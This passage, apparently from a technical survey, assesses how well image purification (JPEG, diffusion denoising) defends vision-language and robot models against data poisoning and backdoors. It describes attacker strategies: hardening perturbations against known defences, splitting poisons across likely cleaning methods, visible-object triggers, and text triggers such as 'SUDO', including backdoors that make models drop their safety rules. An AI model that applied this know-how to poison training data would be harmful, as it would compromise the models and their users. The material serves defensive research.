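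Hardening doesn't enlarge the perturbation budget, so coarser JPEG compression leaves fewer brightness patterns that can survive, though it doesn't rule them all out. In a flat block whose clean coefficients are all zero, a change survives only if it moves a coefficient by at least half a quantization step. If the poisoner uses the whole budget of 8 grey levels on a single pattern in such a block, any of the 64 patterns can survive at quality 75, but only 61 can at quality 50, 25 at quality 20, and 16 at quality 10, mostly broad ones. Textured blocks give the poisoner more room because their coefficients often lie close to a rounding boundary.

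### Hardened poisons in fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues used a smooth approximation of JPEG to harden Shadowcast's poisoned images against compression, then compressed every training image and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the results. The hardened poisons had higher success rates than the ordinary ones in most settings, but even without hardening, the poisons stayed effective in three of the four tasks.

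A similar test used random resizing and cropping during training. Poisons prepared for these changes again worked better than unprepared ones, even though the poisoner knew only what kind of change to expect, not how the training run would crop each image.

Making one ordinary poison took 86 seconds on average on a single A4000, a workstation GPU, so 50 poisons would take a little over an hour. Hardening them against JPEG should add little time, because compression takes far less computation than running the vision encoder. Hardening them against diffusion would take much longer, because the poisoner has to run the purifier repeatedly for every image.

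Hardening a poison against one kind of damage may also help it survive another. Miao and colleagues hardened DP²-VL with random blur, noise, resizing, cropping and covering, and most of its effect also survived JPEG compression and DiffPure.

### The range of settings an attack prepares for

A poisoner rarely knows which JPEG quality the defender will choose. Lin and colleagues studied how a mismatch between the assumed and actual quality affects Qwen3-VL-8B, using perturbed inputs to the finished model.

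An earlier attack, PRAC, regained part of its effect when it was hardened against a known compression setting. JPEG at quality 75 cut its success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimising the attack through JPEG raised the rate to 53.3%, recovering 44% of the loss.

For the mismatch test, Lin and colleagues used 126 photos containing text, with perturbations of up to 8 levels. They attacked each photo in several ways and counted only the attack that did the most harm. They had hardened one of the original attacks for JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, and then added another hardened for qualities from 10 to 95. Some tests used the same differentiable version of JPEG through which they had optimised the two hardened attacks.

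| JPEG used as the defence | Score, original attacks | Score, with the wider attack added |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable, quality 10 | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Differentiable, quality 20 | 70.6% | 58.5% |
| Differentiable, quality 30 | 59.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, quality 20 | 66.9% | 57.1% |
| Standard, quality 30 | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| Standard, quality 50 | 47.9% | 47.1% |

Part of JPEG's apparent strength at quality 20 came from the attacker not having prepared for that quality. Once the attack covered it, the score under differentiable JPEG fell by about 12 points. Some of that drop could come from simply adding another attack, which can only lower a worst-case score, but this effect seems small because the score at quality 50 fell by just 0.8 points.

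JPEG still helped against the wider attack, and coarser compression still worked better than gentler compression. The model scored 22.8% without a defence, 51.9% with JPEG at quality 30 and 73.0% at quality 10. This fits the count above, since an attacker can prepare for quality 10 but has fewer usable patterns at that setting.

### Larger perturbations built for the web

Lin and colleagues also tested perturbations of up to 64 levels on one product photo in a web-shop page. They designed these to withstand random combinations of JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, typical of the changes a website or a simple defence might make to a photo.

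The four-step Divide and Conquer purifier, which uses diffusion, lowered accuracy on clean pages by about 3 points. It protected the model better than simpler methods that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that. With the diffusion purifier, the model chose correctly on 85.0% of the attacked pages, compared with 40.0% with either JPEG at quality 60 or colour values reduced to 3 bits, and 33.8% with added noise. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, diffusion reached 78.3% and the best simple method 28.3%. Compressing to JPEG quality 10 raised the first model's accuracy on attacked pages to 68.3%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points.

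The attacker designed the poisons to survive JPEG, noise and blur, but not diffusion, so this comparison favours the diffusion purifier. It fairly represents an attacker who expects ordinary web processing, but it doesn't show how well diffusion would work against an attacker who expects it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Lin and colleagues also tested that case. The attacker knew the cleaning method and its settings, and optimised the perturbation through that method on the same page used for scoring. For methods that involve random noise, the attack averaged over different noise draws, and the researchers scored the result on new ones. They used 60 pages for most methods and 20 for SSNI and DiffCAP.

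| Cleaning method | Clean cost in points | Correct, attacker unaware of it | Correct, attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with stronger noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Noise of 16 levels, no denoising | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
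| SSNI (20 pages) | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP (20 pages) | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

JPEG compression at quality 60 offered almost no protection against this attacker. Accuracy was 8.3%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five products, because the attack steers the model to one specific wrong product. With two of the diffusion purifiers, accuracy fell by 30 points or more but stayed above 50%.

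Stronger noise outside the mask helped most, raising accuracy against the informed attacker by 23 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by another 2.3 points. That drop would probably be larger on text-heavy images.

All the figures in the last column are upper limits, because a longer or better attack could lower them. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for three times as long on 20 pages and restarted it once, accuracy at the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%. With the standard Divide and Conquer settings, it fell only from 97.5% to 95%. They don't report this check for the version with stronger noise, so its 80.8% may be too high.

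At the usual poisoning budget of 8 levels, the informed attack was tested on only ten pages, and the standard version of Divide and Conquer kept 70% of the answers correct. Ten pages are too few for a reliable figure, but such attacks are clearly possible even with a small budget.

*PureProof* (2026) likewise found that attackers can perturb images so that they still mislead finished VLMs after diffusion purification.

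### What a poisoner can and can't do

Someone attacking a finished model can optimise for the exact page and defence in use, but a poisoner has to publish the images before the defender chooses a cleaning method. Perturbations that protect published pictures from AI editing have the same weakness, and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) examines how well they survive purification after release. In one of its tests on an ordinary image classifier, an attack that didn't account for purification reduced accuracy to 0%, and DiffPure and the paper's own purifier, EditorClean, each restored much of the lost accuracy.

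Choosing the cleaning method after the images have been poisoned helps the defender only if the choice is hard to predict. Many developers use default settings and the same few public diffusion models, and some publish their full data pipeline. A poisoner can copy such a pipeline and test the whole attack on it. A defender gets some protection by keeping the settings private and using a lower JPEG quality or a higher noise level than most others use.

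Keeping the random draws secret helps less. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the informed attacker succeeded without knowing the draws used for scoring, by preparing for the average draw.

A poisoner can also use many images, so that the attack doesn't depend on any one of them surviving. Suppose that each of 200 poisons has an independent 25% chance of surviving purification. About 50 will survive, and the chance that fewer than 30 do is below one in a thousand. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 30 working poisons were enough for a success rate above 60% on the tasks with a simple label. Purification usually weakens real poisons partially instead of either removing them or leaving them intact, so these numbers only illustrate the advantage.

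A poisoner who doesn't know which cleaning method the defender will use can split the poisons among the likely ones. If 200 poisons are divided equally among four methods, 50 will be designed to survive whichever of the four the defender picks. This requires four times as many poisons as when the method is known, which matters more in a set of 3,500 examples than in one of 665,000.

Poisoning also has a harder goal than attacking a finished model. Lin and colleagues' attack only had to make one wrong product the most likely answer on one page. A feature-matching poison has to resemble concept A closely enough after cleaning that what the model learns from it carries over to new photos of A. No result in Lin and colleagues' paper shows how often a hardened perturbation would achieve this against diffusion, so the 57.5% figure is a reason to test hardened poisons but can't be used to estimate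 how well they would work.

### Room for stronger poisons

Hong and colleagues warn that their success doesn't mean clean-label poisoning is harmless. The poisons in their classifier tests had a budget of 16 levels, but most failed against denoising that they say is guaranteed only against changes of 2 levels. Unless that guarantee is too cautious, current attacks don't fully use their budget. Hong and colleagues also argue that researchers have studied poisoning in settings that favour the attacker.

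They contrast this with trained classifiers behind a diffusion denoiser, where known attacks are already close to the worst case. If a proof guarantees at least 50% accuracy, for example, a practical attack may bring accuracy down to about 55%.

Hong and colleagues recommend testing any new, stronger poison against denoising. Most of the poisons that researchers have cleaned so far weren't designed to withstand a diffusion purifier. The near-zero attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are therefore good evidence that denoising removes existing poisons, but weaker evidence that it will remove future ones.

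### Smooth perturbations

Broad, smooth changes largely pass through both JPEG and diffusion without any preparation.

A perturbation can survive in the pixels and still stop misleading the model. When Lin and colleagues shrank, compressed and enlarged the product photos, nearly all the smooth perturbations failed, while the hardened ones still misled the model on 31 pages, down from 37. An unhardened perturbation may depend on a precise combination of small changes, and even mild processing can disrupt that combination while leaving most of the perturbation's energy in place.

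Smooth poisons have also worked in training. On CIFAR-10, two of them kept most of their effect after diffusion denoising alone. None of the VLM fine-tuning experiments tested a poison designed to be smooth.

### Visible triggers

A purifier treats a visible backdoor trigger as part of the picture. Two studies measured how well such triggers withstand compression in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and instructions and output robot movements. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers, and *BadVLA* (2025) used a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. In both studies, the robot works normally until the trigger appears and then fails at its task.

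Both papers define attack success as the share of the robot's usual success that the trigger removes, lowered if the robot also does worse without the trigger. The table shows averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Processing of the camera images | Attack success, *Inject Once Survive Later* | Attack success, *BadVLA* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 93.3% | 98.8% |
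| JPEG, quality 40 | 89.4% | 96.6% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Added noise, strongest setting | 91.5% | 94.1% |

A mug is still recognisable after JPEG compression at quality 20, which would erase most invisible perturbations. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poison's survival to the model recognising the object rather than a fragile detail of the image.

These experiments differ from data poisoning because the researchers controlled the training itself and processed the images given to the finished model, not the ones it trained on. When they tried adding triggered examples to the training data, as a poisoner would, the attack succeeded in only 7.8% of cases on average in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, after a user had fine-tuned the model on clean data. In *BadVLA*'s comparison, the poisoned model failed at every task with or without the trigger, which counts as 0% attack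 success. The table therefore shows that compression would leave a visible trigger recognisable, but not how often such a trigger in a training set would produce a working backdoor.

Backdoor triggers have worked when planted in VLM training sets. *BackdoorVLM* covers five attack goals, including making the model refuse requests, insert malicious content or drop its safety rules. Its LLaVA-1.5 model was trained with a frozen encoder and at most 5% poisoned data, which is similar to the setup in which a developer would use purification.

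A trigger can be an image blended into the photo rather than an object. One attack in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) blends in a picture of a bomb at 40% strength, which can change a pixel by as much as 102 levels, nearly 13 times the usual limit on an invisible perturbation. A purifier strong enough to remove the trigger would also destroy the photo.

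### Triggers and falsehoods in the text

Cleaning the images can't affect a trigger in the user's question. The same paper lists several such triggers, including the word "SUDO" at the start of the text, a request written in the style of the Bible, and a single Chinese character. The images in these training examples can be ordinary, so a developer would have to look for the attacks in the questions and answers.

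A poisoner can create a mismatched pair by pairing an ordinary photo of A with a text about B, with no trigger or perturbation. The photo already has the features of A, so training ties them directly to B's text. Purification alters the photo slightly, but the photo still shows A and the text is still false. In the Poisoned-MRAG experiment by Liu and colleagues, purifying the retrieval database barely reduced the false answers from such pairs.

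The usual protection against mismatched pairs is to compare each picture with its text. Xu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning datasets are often of much higher quality than pretraining data. But at five seconds per pair, a person would need about 920 hours to check LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples. If the dataset contained 50 false pairs, a developer who checked a random 1% of it would have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one.
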